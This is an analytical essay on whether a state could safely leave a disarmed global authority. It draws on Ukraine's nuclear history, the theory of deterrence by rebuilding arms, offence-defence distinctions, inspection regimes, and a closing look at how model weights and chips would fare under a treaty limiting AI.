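Ukraine left the Soviet Union before it signed any of the three agreements, so it did not give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for permission to leave. It left with Yeltsin's help, after a referendum in which 90% of voters chose independence. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a member needs arms to leave, but much better evidence about whether it can remain independent after giving them up.

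Before Ukraine became independent, the nuclear weapons on its soil were, if anything, an obstacle to independence. Parliament declared in July 1990 that Ukraine would become a non-nuclear state, partly in reaction to the Chernobyl disaster. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote the clause, also feared that Moscow would never let go of a country whose missiles were tied to Moscow's command system. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair 1993) reports that during the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to threaten an invasion. The thousands of nuclear weapons in Ukraine gave it no protection, because the people making the threat commanded them.

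Ukraine's case is relevant to a global authority that stations its weapons in member states, because a departing member might be left hosting an arsenal that it can't use and that the authority badly wants back. Handing over the arsenal may be a sensible way to secure a peaceful exit, but the member then has to live alongside the authority without those weapons for as long as both exist.

The Budapest bargain worked well where the two sides could exchange things at the same time. Ukraine sent warheads and received fuel, and if either side had cheated, the other could have stopped. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders created a commitment problem, because Ukraine had completed its side of the bargain by 1996 while Russia's obligation had no end date. Signs of this problem were visible early. In January 1992 Vladimir Lukin, a liberal ally of Yeltsin, advised using Crimea and economic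 pressure to make Ukraine do what Russia wanted. That May, two days before the Lisbon Protocol, the Russian parliament declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal.

### Outside guarantees as a substitute for capability

A promise from the former centre is weakest when the departing member most needs it, so the member has reason to seek a guarantee from an outside power. A guarantee deters an attacker by increasing the losses it expects. In the earlier table of three departing members, the centre expected to gain 85 by coercing the unarmed member and 10 by coercing the one with some arms. If an outside power's intervention would make the centre lose a further 100, the centre would be deterred from attacking the unarmed member only if it put the chance of intervention above 85%, whereas a chance above 10% would be enough to protect the member with some arms.

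A guarantee is therefore a poor replacement for a member's own forces but a very useful addition to them. In 2014 Ukraine's army was weak and nobody had promised to fight for it. By 2022 its army was much stronger and, with the help of foreign weapons, stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv. Mearsheimer had underestimated what a conventional defence could do, though he may still be right that it can't deter Russia by itself.

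The current debate on protecting Ukraine after the war is largely about how to make a promise to intervene credible. NATO membership would bring what Lawfare describes as extended nuclear deterrence, the prospect that the United States might answer an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons. Some doubt the United States would do so, and others fear the promise could lead to a wider war. In December 2025 President Zelensky offered to give up Ukraine's bid for membership in return for binding guarantees. He said the United States had proposed guarantees lasting 15 years, and he wanted them to last for decades.

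In January 2026 Britain and France declared that they intended to station troops in Ukraine after a ceasefire. Troops make a promise more believable because an attacker might kill some of them, and their government would then find it hard to stay out. Governments hesitate to send them for the same reason, and Russia has said it would treat them as targets. Many Ukrainians put more trust in a large army of their own, with or without foreign guarantees. In a 2014 survey, 49% of respondents wanted their country to have nuclear weapons again, up from a previous high of 33% in 1994.

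A state leaving a universal authority would have fewer options than Ukraine had, because every possible guarantor would be a member bound by the authority's rules and perhaps already disarmed under them. A group of members could promise to defend any state that left lawfully, but they could keep the promise only if they had enough forces of their own to oppose the authority.

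## Whether a disarmed world can be stable if states can rearm

Members that had disarmed might still be able to help a departing state if they could rebuild their forces quickly. Several writers on nuclear weapons have argued that the ability to rebuild could keep the peace by itself, because if a state cheated on an abolition treaty, its rivals would soon rearm. But they were thinking of rough equals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, and a global authority that already had an army would be a much harder opponent.

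### Deterrence without weapons

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that a war between disarmed states could begin as a race to rearm, because people would still know how to build weapons. The safety of a disarmed world would therefore depend on how much a state could gain by rearming first, and Schelling thought negotiators should try to keep that gain small.

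Jonathan Schell based a proposal on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government, which he thought the world had virtually no interest in. States would keep the capacity to rebuild their weapons, under inspection, so a state that rearmed would only bring back the Cold War balance. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, quotes Schell's summary of this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory". Schell also wanted states to keep missile defences. A cheating state would have few missiles, all untested, so a large and well-tested defence might stop them.

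Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst, proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals" in 1995 and edited a book about them two years later. States would take their weapons apart but keep the warheads, missiles and guidance systems, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. The proposal is closer to storing arms than to latency, and it would give everyone much less time to react if a state rearmed.

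The United States already applies part of this reasoning. As Ford recounts, it has cut its deployed warheads since the 1990s while keeping others in reserve, and in 2010 the Obama administration expected better factories to let it shrink that reserve too. But the United States still had thousands of finished weapons, so its policy provides little evidence on whether factories could substitute for all of them.

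### How long a cheat would be alone

Suppose that country A starts rebuilding in secret and needs T_A months to produce usable weapons. Country B detects this after D months, starts its own programme at once and needs T_B months. A alone is armed for

D + T_B − T_A

months. If both countries need 12 months and B takes three to notice, A has a lead of three months. If B can cut its own time to eight months, it finishes in month 11, a month before A, and the lead disappears.

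But A can prepare just as well as B. If both need the same time to rearm, T_A and T_B cancel out and the lead is always D.

| A needs | B needs | B notices after | Time left before A is armed | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 3 months | 9 months | None |
| 8 months | 8 months | 3 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
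| 2 months | 2 months | 3 months | None | 3 months |

Each country is safer if it can rebuild faster than its rivals, so each has a reason to shorten its rebuilding time. If they all do so, the lead stays the same, but they lose time they could have used for diplomacy. If B suspects A of rearming and has nine months left, it could demand an inspection and perhaps learn that the suspicious building makes medical isotopes. With only one month left, B would probably start building before asking, and A would see it doing so.

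A hidden programme is usually slower than an open one, but A can still finish before B because it can stop hiding once it is caught. Suppose that any country needs 12 months to rearm in secret but only eight in the open, and that B catches A after three months and starts its own open programme. A's three months of secret work are worth two months of open work, so A needs six more and finishes in month nine. B finishes in month 11, two months later. Catching A earlier is the only change that shortens this lead without also helping the next cheat.

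Detection is partly political. Ford cites David Kay, a former weapons inspector, who observed that governments tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force hard choices. Between the world wars, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. If B's cabinet argued for four months about whether the evidence was good enough, A's lead would grow from three months to seven. B might also rearm more slowly than it expected, because the engineers who had built weapons would have retired and their successors would never have made one.

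A hidden stock of material would be worse. Schelling pointed out in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) that his freezer could hold enough plutonium for a bomb. He believed that a "responsible" government would make sure it had such material for a crisis, and would have to assume that other governments had done the same. If hidden plutonium let A finish in four months while B still needed 12, A's lead would be 11 months. Because of the same problem, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought a balance might be more stable if arsenals were not extremely small. Ten hidden warheads would make little difference between countries that had hundreds each, but they could be decisive if no other country had any.

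### Using the lead

A three-month lead is dangerous only if A can use it to keep B from catching up. Schelling describes several ways A might try. It could bomb the places where B was rebuilding and demand surrender, or kill B's leaders. It could also threaten a nuclear attack unless B let in A's inspectors to find and dismantle B's programme. A might sincerely regard any of these as self-defence.

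B's plants therefore have to survive an attack. Rebuilding requires a store of plutonium or enriched uranium, a workshop to shape it, an assembly plant, missiles and a communications network. Suppose B has one site for each, and each site has an 80% chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance that all five survive is only 33%. If B has two sites for each, and either can do the job alone, the chance that at least one of each survives is 82%.

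The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think deep tunnels could protect such sites quite well. Ford doubts that this is enough, because components stored in separate caverns don't make an arsenal unless they can work together after an attack. A missile submarine on patrol is much easier to protect, since an enemy has to find and sink it. Duplicating every plant also gives inspectors more places to watch and, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control would suggest, may require the country to reveal more targets.

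Schelling expected a disarmed world to be "a nervous world". A dozen or more countries would keep hair-trigger plans to rearm and lists of foreign plants to attack, and any crisis could become a nuclear crisis. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009), a reply to Schelling, argues that states can resist the urge to strike first and that a disarmed world would be more stable than he feared.

Some of Schelling's evidence supports Bollfrass. By his count, one side had nuclear weapons in about eight wars since 1945 and never used them, even in Vietnam, where the United States failed to win. The United States was also the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from building a bomb. But defeat in Vietnam did not threaten the United States' survival. Schelling was mainly worried about a war on the scale of World War II, the only war in which anyone has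 used nuclear weapons. He asked whether a government would accept defeat in such a war without using them, and it is hard to be confident that it would.

Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to fire their weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford questions the basis for this confidence, since a country's plans can change quickly when it has a temporary monopoly and fears losing it. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that weapons returned to service early in a crisis would be stabilizing. Ford replies that if assembled weapons are so stabilizing, it is hard to see why states should dismantle them.

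Schelling's suggestion for stopping a rearmament race has a similar drawback. He thought the rivals "might, just might" agree to rearm together, each building a small deterrent force under the inspections that had policed disarmament. This could prevent a war, but the world would no longer be disarmed.

### Whether politics has to change first

Deterrence through the threat to rearm also depends on states wanting nuclear weapons mainly because others might have them. Suppose a small country fears a neighbour with ten times as many tanks. If it rebuilds its nuclear weapons, the neighbour will rebuild too. The small country may still prefer that both have nuclear weapons to facing the tanks without any, in which case the neighbour's ability to rebuild would not deter it. Ford notes that writers on weaponless deterrence had paid little attention to this case. Within a global authority, it matters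 to any member that is weaker than its neighbours.

Each country's ability to rebuild also gives others a reason to acquire the same ability. Some would do so through civil nuclear power, much as today's latent states have done. Ford describes a possible "wildfire", in which one country's decision to rearm sets off many others. The number of pairs of potential rivals rises from ten with five countries to 780 with forty. If dozens of countries can rebuild, the balance at zero weapons seems unlikely to be simpler than the Cold War's, although Schell thought it would be.

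In *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998), the political scientist Charles Glaser argues that if the major powers are on good terms, their arsenals pose little danger, so abolition would gain little. If they are on bad terms, a disarmed world would be more dangerous than an armed one because states would race to rearm. This is a good objection to relying on abolition to prevent deliberate war. It is weaker when the concern is accidents and theft, which can happen even when relations are good and which abolition would make much less likely.

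Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) favor abolition, but in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* they also argue that governments can prevent nuclear war only if they concentrate more on politics than on the number and quality of weapons. If they are right, a treaty that sets rebuilding times to the nearest month is little use to governments that still expect to fight one another. Better relations would help with everything in the timing model, because governments that don't fear one another allow closer inspections and wait longer before they react.

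Relations between states can get worse again, and a treaty meant to last a century has to allow for that. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, points out that the case for virtual abolition relies on the same ideas about self-help that people normally use to argue against disarmament. A state does not have to trust its rivals if it can rearm when they do. Acton asks under what conditions states would have little reason to rearm merely because they feared that another state might. On the timing model, they would need three things that no government has ever had together: early detection, plants that could survive an attack, and confidence that nobody had a hidden stock.

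Acton, Ifft and McLaughlin (2011), in *Arms Control and Deterrence*, expect nuclear deterrence to keep a vital role for some time after the world reaches zero nuclear weapons. According to Ford, they and others cite the ban on biological weapons as a hopeful precedent, because states agreed to it even though the technology is widespread. Ford finds this less encouraging, since the treaty has no verification system and some members have kept secret programmes. He thinks the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons can help countries manage with fewer of them, but he is much less sure that it could make a world without them stable.

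### When the authority is already armed

Now suppose that A is a member that wants to leave and B is a global authority with forces in being. The authority needs no time to rebuild, so T_B is zero. If it notices the member's programme after D months, then for

T_A − D

months it faces a member that it knows is rearming but that has not yet finished. With the earlier figures this is nine months. Between equals, those nine months gave diplomacy a chance. Here they give the authority time to attack.

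Schell's deterrent largely fails here because it worked by threatening to restore a balance, and the authority and the member never had one. In Schelling's terms, the authority has already won the race to rearm. The authority may still hold back because it fears a long occupation or the anger of other members, but it has little reason to fear the member's factories if its inspectors know where they are.

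The member could try to rebuild before the authority noticed. If rebuilding took two months and detection took three, it would succeed. But the authority would know in advance that the member could do this. In Powell's model, a large and sudden shift in power tempts the stronger side to fight early, so the council might demand that the member hand over its plants before the member had decided whether to rebuild.

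A safer course is to combine latency with forces in being. If the member's existing army can keep the authority's troops away from its factories for H months, the member can finish rebuilding when

H ≥ T_A − D.

An army that could hold out for five months would protect a state that needed up to eight months to rearm. Croatia's police and reservists gave the republic time to build a stronger army in much this way. But Croatia could also import weapons, and a state leaving a universal authority might find nobody willing to sell to it.

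### Many latent members acting together

One member that is able to rearm may have no chance against the authority, but twenty together might. Harald Müller, a German specialist in arms control, argued that other countries could deter a state from breaking an abolition treaty by threatening to rebuild and combine their forces against it. Members could make the same threat against an authority that refused to let one of them leave.

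Suppose the authority has 100 brigades and each of 20 disarmed members could rebuild ten, for a total of 200. The members all start rebuilding at once, and the authority can subdue one a month. If rebuilding takes 12 months, only eight members finish, and their 80 brigades are too few to match the authority's. If it takes six months, 14 members finish, with 140 brigades. Even with the slower rebuilding, the members might still match the authority if it had to leave troops in each member it subdued, as Hamilton expected a federal army would. If it left five brigades in each, it would have only 40 free after a year to face the remaining members' 80.

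Each member would also have to trust the others to start. The first to open its factories would be the authority's obvious target, while a member that waited could still benefit if the others won. Suppose for simplicity that eleven of the twenty members are enough to succeed, so each needs at least ten of the other nineteen to join. If each of those nineteen independently has a 30% chance of joining, the chance of reaching ten is about 3%. It rises to 50% if each has a 50% chance, and to about 97% if each has a 70% chance. The same coalition could therefore be formidable or collapse, depending on whether its members expected it to work. The authority could break it up without defeating every member, by offering a few of them better terms so that the rest expected it to fail.

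Members could reduce these doubts by agreeing beforehand that they must all start rebuilding if a state is attacked while leaving lawfully, and they might even hold drills. But the authority could still achieve its aim before they were able to respond. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz worried that an aggressor could seize a city such as Hamburg before its disarmed victims had rebuilt, and that they would then not think the city worth a nuclear war. The remaining members would face the same choice if the authority occupied a departing member's capital in a week. Each government would have to explain to its voters why they should risk their own cities to reverse an occupation that had already happened.

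If the weapons were nuclear, the coalition might not want to carry out its threat. Ford reports a similar doubt about whether any American president would restart production if that would spread nuclear weapons around the world. Suppose 14 members did rebuild, forced the authority to back down and then kept their weapons. With the same one-in-a-thousand yearly risk for each holder as before, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next fifty years would be about 50%. The coalition would have protected one member's right to leave by bringing back the danger the authority was created to prevent. Brigades would not bring back that danger, but they would be enough only if the authority had no nuclear weapons or was unwilling to use them.

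## Separating the capacity to defend territory from the capacity for catastrophe

Different rules can apply to brigades and warheads. Members could keep the arms that make their country hard to occupy, while the authority alone held anything that could kill on a global scale. A member could then be above the exit threshold and below the catastrophe threshold more because of the kinds of weapons it had than because of their number.

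At a disarmament conference in Geneva in 1932, governments accepted a similar principle called "qualitative disarmament". They would either prohibit certain classes of weapon to every state or have them "internationalised". According to the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), the conference asked its experts to identify the weapons that were most offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. An authority concerned with global catastrophe would need different criteria.

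### Four tests for sorting capabilities

One test is how far the harm from a single use of a weapon can spread. A mortar bomb kills people near where it lands, while an epidemic can cross every border.

Another way to separate the two capacities is by how many people would have to cooperate to cause a catastrophe. An army with rifles would need millions of soldiers to kill on a global scale. Many of them might refuse, and everyone else would notice the preparations. A small team with a weapon that could kill as many people can work unseen, and perhaps nobody in it will object.

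Reversibility matters too. A government can call its troops home after a mistaken order, but nobody can call back a virus.

The last test is whether a member would need longer to turn a permitted capability into a prohibited one than the others would need to notice and respond. If a factory would take 18 months to switch to prohibited work, inspectors would take three months to notice and the authority would take another six to act, there are nine months to spare. If the switch would take only a week, the factory could be doing prohibited work before inspectors noticed, so permitting one activity in effect permits both.

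A capability with global reach that needs few people and can't be stopped should belong to the authority, whatever its purpose. For everything else, the conversion time shows whether members can safely keep it. Weapons that pass these tests can still be used for mass killing. In Rwanda in 1994, killers with machetes and light weapons murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, and nations would keep all those weapons under these tests.

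### Defensive weapons and safe weapons

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that two things largely determine whether a state can protect itself without frightening others. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether taking territory is easier than holding it. If a dollar spent on anti-tank missiles offsets three dollars spent on tanks, the defence has the advantage. The second is offence-defence distinguishability, which is whether the weapons that protect a country differ from those it would need to attack another. Both affect a member of a global authority that wants to be able to leave.

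| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look different** | A member can protect itself cheaply without threatening its neighbours | The authority knows which arms to allow, but they protect a member poorly |
| **Defensive arms look the same** | A member can protect itself, but its neighbours can't be sure what it intends | A member can protect itself only with arms that threaten its neighbours |

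Jervis counted missile submarines as defensive because their missiles could punish an attacker but could not find and destroy the attacker's submarines. He was not trying to sort weapons by the scale of harm they could do, and a single such submarine might kill millions of people. A tank is more useful for invasion but can't endanger the world. An authority that asked only whether a weapon was defensive might therefore confiscate the tanks and leave members with the submarines.

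In 1932 the experts found it very hard to say which weapons were offensive. Hugh Gibson, acting chairman of the American delegation, reported that Britain wanted to classify armed and armoured vehicles over 25 tons as offensive. France would include only tanks of about 70 tons, since lighter ones could not be used against permanent fortifications. By July, according to Hansard (1932), Britain was proposing to abolish tanks above 20 tons. The Auckland Star (1932) reported a Belgian suggestion to count as offensive any aeroplane that could drop bombs, weighed 1,500 kilograms or had a 550-horsepower engine, but the air committee could not agree on a definition.

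Some of this was self-interest. Gibson's telegram describes how the countries defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties denied them, while France resisted any limit on mechanized warfare. But the question was also hard. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at.

The experts had less trouble with gas and disease. The fourteen states on the committee disagreed about whether gas was offensive, but agreed unanimously that it threatened civilians, because nobody controls it after its release. The League of Nations report adds that there is "no sure method of arresting" the effects of an epidemic. The committee was in effect judging these weapons by their reach and reversibility, which suggests that governments can agree on what is catastrophic more easily than on what is offensive.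 But agreeing required little of the states, since many had already renounced the use of these weapons and the committee left enforcement for others to work out. The Soviet delegation objected that a ban on use in wartime did nothing about preparations in peacetime.

Later critics doubt that the offence-defence balance matters as much as Jervis thought. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examines railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He concludes that technology occasionally favours offence or defence, but that governments' perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If he is right, defensive arms may not discourage an authority from using force, though they could still make an occupation harder to sustain.

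Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when the defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive arms, so buying them does little to show that a state is peaceful. A member of the authority with a secret weapons laboratory would buy the same anti-tank missiles as a member with nothing to hide.

### Armies designed to fight at home

In the 1970s and 1980s, European peace researchers tried to design armies that could defend a country but not invade one. They called this non-offensive defence. *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (1990), which Boserup and Neild wrote with several other contributors, includes a chapter by the Danish researcher Anders Boserup on "mutual defensive superiority". In this condition, each side's defence (D) is stronger than the other's attack (O):

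D_A > O_B and D_B > O_A.

Two countries that each have a defensive strength of 60 and an offensive strength of 20 could both feel safe, and neither would need to match the other's spending.

Bjørn Møller, another Danish researcher, looked at what an army could do as a whole. He thought the delegates of 1932 had been wrong to look at individual weapons, because almost any weapon can help an attacker. In one design he favoured, local units with anti-tank weapons and hidden supplies form a fixed "web" across the country. A few armoured units, the "spiders", draw fuel and ammunition from the web, so they can move quickly inside it but would be nearly helpless across the border. Inspectors could learn more by checking for the fuel trucks and mobile air defences that an invasion would need than from the weight of a tank.

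Møller admitted that large countries were a problem. They need mobile forces to cover their own territory, and such forces can also invade a small neighbour. Another drawback is that the defender's towns become the battlefield.

Several European countries have long relied on territorial defence, though none fits the theory exactly. Switzerland trains most of its men as part-time soldiers, and in the Cold War it prepared bridges and tunnels for demolition. It also studied nuclear weapons on and off from 1945 until 1988, so a government with an unthreatening army may still be interested in catastrophic weapons.

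Finland can call up about 280,000 soldiers from a population of 5.6 million. When the Soviet Union invaded in 1939, the Finns held out for 105 days and inflicted very heavy losses. They had to give up about a tenth of their territory but kept their independence. This is one of the better examples of a small country making conquest too damaging for a much larger one. But Finland now also has cruise missiles that can hit targets hundreds of kilometres away, and it joined NATO in 2023.

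Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have volunteer home-defence forces, but the countries are too small for their armies to retreat and wear an invader down. In 2022 Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that NATO planned to let Russia overrun her country and to liberate it only after 180 days. Making an occupation difficult for the invader is little comfort to the people who have to live through it. The Baltic states have since ordered American rocket launchers that can fire up to 300 kilometres, partly to hit an invading army before it arrives.

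The Baltic states and Finland left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in December 2025 and January 2026. A minefield is about as defensive as a weapon can be, since it can't cross a border. A global authority could tolerate mines without risking catastrophe, though it might have good reason not to, because they go on killing civilians for decades after a war.

### Cheap interceptors over Ukraine

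Recent fighting in Ukraine offers some evidence that a poorer country can afford to defend itself. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed drones, which cost as little as $35,000 each, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). A Patriot missile that might shoot one down costs over $3 million. Ukraine has therefore developed small interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000. By March 2026 they accounted for a third of the aerial targets Ukraine destroyed.

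In February the interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, roughly one for every four flights. President Zelensky had claimed a success rate above 60%, perhaps because he counted only flights that found a target. Even if every flight used up an interceptor, destroying a drone would cost about $13,000 to $21,000, which is less than the price of a Shahed.

Ukraine has had less success against missiles. In May its forces stopped 92% of about 8,150 drones but only 53% of 211 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to defence ministry figures reported by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency.

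Russia also adapted quickly. It launched about 350 faster, jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down a smaller share of the drones, according to figures from the Ukrainian news site Texty.org.ua in Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*. By late September Ukraine was stopping 55% of the jet drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that captured documents show Russia planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

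A defensive advantage may therefore last only a few months. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), states do best when the defence has a strong advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, their position worsens and then improves, so a slight defensive advantage may be worth much less than a strong one.

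Because the advantage changes so quickly, a treaty could not simply list the interceptors that members may keep. A list from February 2026 would have been out of date by July. Members would need the right to develop new weapons, and the engineers and workshops to build them. Those workshops could also build attack drones. If the authority controlled trade, members might have trouble getting parts.

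### Applying the tests

The tests give clear answers for some capabilities and not for others. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Capability | Reach of the harm | People needed for a global catastrophe | Can others stop the harm? | Time to convert to prohibited use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light infantry weapons | A few kilometres | Millions | Usually | No direct route |
| Air defence | Up to a few hundred kilometres | No realistic number | Usually | No direct route, but quick to turn on ground targets |
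| Long-range missiles | Thousands of kilometres | Few, if they have nuclear warheads | Sometimes | Short if warheads exist, years if not |
| Pathogen research | Worldwide | Possibly few | Not reliably | Possibly short |
| Cyber tools | Worldwide | Possibly few | Often, but perhaps too late | Almost none |

Members could safely keep light infantry weapons, at least as far as the rest of the world is concerned, because doing a thousand times as much damage with rifles takes about a thousand times as many soldiers. Drones could weaken this link between damage and troop numbers if software let one person control ten thousand of them.

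States could also keep air defence, although it can help an aggressor. In 1973 Egypt could attack Israeli forces in Sinai because its anti-aircraft missiles covered the battlefield, and Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. Neighbours might reasonably want limits on such weapons, but the authority would not need to own them.

The danger from long-range missiles depends mostly on the warhead, so range alone is a poor guide. A Shahed drone can fly well over 1,000 kilometres on a small petrol engine, but it would take an enormous number of them with ordinary warheads to threaten civilization. Short-range drones can also reach distant targets, as in June 2025, when Ukraine hid them in trucks, had them driven deep into Russia and attacked bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. Ballistic missiles share much of their technology with rockets that launch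 satellites, so restricting them might require the authority to supervise members' space programmes.

Sorting works much less well for pathogen research. A laboratory that develops vaccines may have to study dangerous organisms, using much the same staff and equipment as a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A violation therefore depends partly on purpose, a test the American consultants of 1946 tried to avoid for uranium. The authority could run the few most dangerous kinds of research itself and license the rest. But it would have no scarce material like uranium to control, and a monopoly on all pathogen research would leave countries without the laboratories they need in an epidemic.

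Cyber tools are the hardest to sort into those that defend territory and those that could cause catastrophe. A hospital's security staff look for the same weaknesses as a criminal who wants to shut the hospital down. The EastWest Institute's *The Unsettled Question of Offense vs Defense in Cyberwarfare* (2020) concludes that nobody can say whether cyber weapons inherently favour attack or defence, partly because the outcome depends so much on the user's skill. AI systems have since taken over some of the skilled work, so the same operation may now need fewer people. The harm from a cyberattack can also spread much further than the attacker intends. In 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine disabled companies around the world and caused damage that the US government estimated at about $10 billion.

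### Armies that keep inspectors out

Even if members kept only weapons that passed every test, they could use them to protect a capability that didn't. Suppose the authority suspects that a laboratory in the mountainous country with forty thousand reservists is doing prohibited work. It sends inspectors, but soldiers turn them back at the border. If the authority then sent the inspectors with an armed escort, the country could stop it with the same anti-tank missiles it keeps to stop an unjust invasion.

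In Boserup's terms, the member can leave safely if its defence is stronger than the authority's attack (D > O). The authority can force its way into the laboratory only if O > D, and the two conditions can't both be true of the same forces.

The army may not shelter the laboratory for long, though. In the earlier example, the centre had a 40% chance of defeating the member with more arms, at a cost of 60. It valued keeping the member at 100, so it expected to lose 20 by attacking. Now suppose it also thinks there is a probability q that the laboratory will cause a catastrophe costing 10,000, and that winning the war would prevent this. It will attack if

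0.4 × (100 + 10,000q) > 60,

which is true if q is more than 0.5%. An army strong enough to secure the member's exit would not deter a council that saw even a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster. But it might delay the council's troops for long enough to let the laboratory finish its work, and the war would kill many people even if the suspicion was wrong.

Innocent members face this problem too. A council can nearly always find a one-in-a-hundred chance of some danger, and members could not easily tell whether its fear was honest or a pretext. The exit threshold therefore depends on how much the authority suspects a member. A member that can convince others it has no prohibited programme needs a smaller army to leave safely.

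### Inspection by consent and from a distance

One reply to the sheltering objection is to let members keep arms only while they admit inspectors. An honest member would lose little by agreeing if the inspectors did not map its defences. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this concern through "managed access", which lets a country cover sensitive equipment while inspectors look for evidence of chemical weapons. Similarly, inspectors looking for a pathogen laboratory do not need to count the anti-tank missiles nearby.

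The treaty can revoke a member's right to an army if it turns inspectors away, but the army will still be there. The penalty would have to be something the authority could impose without an invasion, such as cutting off trade, medicines or reactor fuel. Members may also hesitate to ask for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

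A member's consent to inspections would also end when it left the authority, unless the treaty treated the two as separate commitments. A departing state could then stop obeying the council and paying its contributions but remain under the inspections and the ban on catastrophic weapons. Ukraine did something like this when it left the Soviet Union and later accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This arrangement would satisfy most reasons for leaving, except a wish to have the banned weapons. But it would do little for a state that considered the inspectors biased, so the inspectors would need to be independent of the council.

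Remote monitoring does not require entering a member's territory. Satellites can spot large factories and missile tests, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Remote monitoring works best on things that are large, hot or loud. A laboratory in an ordinary building is none of these, so it is weakest for pathogens and cyber tools, which are also the hardest to classify as defensive or catastrophic. Cameras inside the building would help, but the member could unplug them. Unplugging them would at least warn the authority, provided that an honest member had little reason to do so.

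### Striking a site instead of occupying a country

If inspection fails, the authority might destroy the laboratory with accurate missiles without occupying the country. It would have no army large enough to hold a member's territory, so the reservists could still prevent an occupation. Because the authority's power to strike would be separate from its power to occupy, D > O and O > D would no longer conflict.

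Ukraine's figures suggest that separating the two capacities is technically possible. If a member could stop 53% of missiles, as Ukraine did in May, and each interception were independent, at least one of three missiles would get through 85% of the time. The same member could shoot down most cheap drones, so the authority could not easily wear it down with them.

However, a strike is a poor way to stop some kinds of work. The authority has to know where a laboratory is, bombing it might release what it contains, and the scientists may survive and start again elsewhere. After the strikes on Iran in 2025, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Better air defences would also make strikes less reliable, so the authority would be tempted to restrict them, even though they are the weapons that most clearly pass the tests.

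The greater worry is that a missile able to hit a laboratory can also hit a power station. The council could tell a departing member to withdraw its notice or lose its electricity, and forty thousand reservists in the mountains could not stop the missiles. If the member valued leaving at 100, the threat of damage it valued at 30 would not keep it in, but the threat of damage it valued at 120 might.

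Bombing has a fairly poor record of forcing governments to give up something they care about. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, by Texty.org.ua's count, without making it surrender. NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 ended with Serbian forces leaving Kosovo, but that took 78 days and probably also depended on Russian pressure and the fear of a ground invasion. The ability to strike therefore gives the centre back some of its power to coerce, but much less than an occupying army would.

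A limit on the number of missiles would reduce it further. With 20 missiles and the same interception rate, about nine would get through, which is enough for several attempts to hit one laboratory but far too few to destroy a national power grid. Nine missiles could still kill a cabinet, and any limit low enough to prevent that would leave the authority unable to strike at all.

The authority's rules could allow strikes only on listed kinds of facility, and only after an independent panel confirms the evidence. A council determined to keep a member might then look for a suspicious building to use as a pretext for a strike in the month the member gives notice. A government planning to leave would be wise to invite inspectors in before giving notice.

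## Retained AI capability and withdrawal from a treaty limiting AI

A large data centre is hot and expensive, so inspectors can find one much more easily than a pathogen laboratory. But the AI model inside it is a file that anyone with access can copy. An authority could therefore take a departing member's data centres but would have no reliable way to take every copy of its models.

### The parts of an AI capability

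A state's AI capability has five main parts: chips, the factories that make them, model weights, researchers and electricity. Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Part | Can others remove it? | Can a state hide it? | Can a state copy or rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Large clusters hardly, small ones more easily | Only with a supply of new chips |
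| Chip factories | Yes | Hardly | Over many years |
| Model weights | Not reliably | Yes | Copying takes little time |
| Researchers | No, but they may emigrate | Only small groups | By training new ones, over years |
| Power supply | Only by harming civilians | Hardly, on a large scale | Over months or years |

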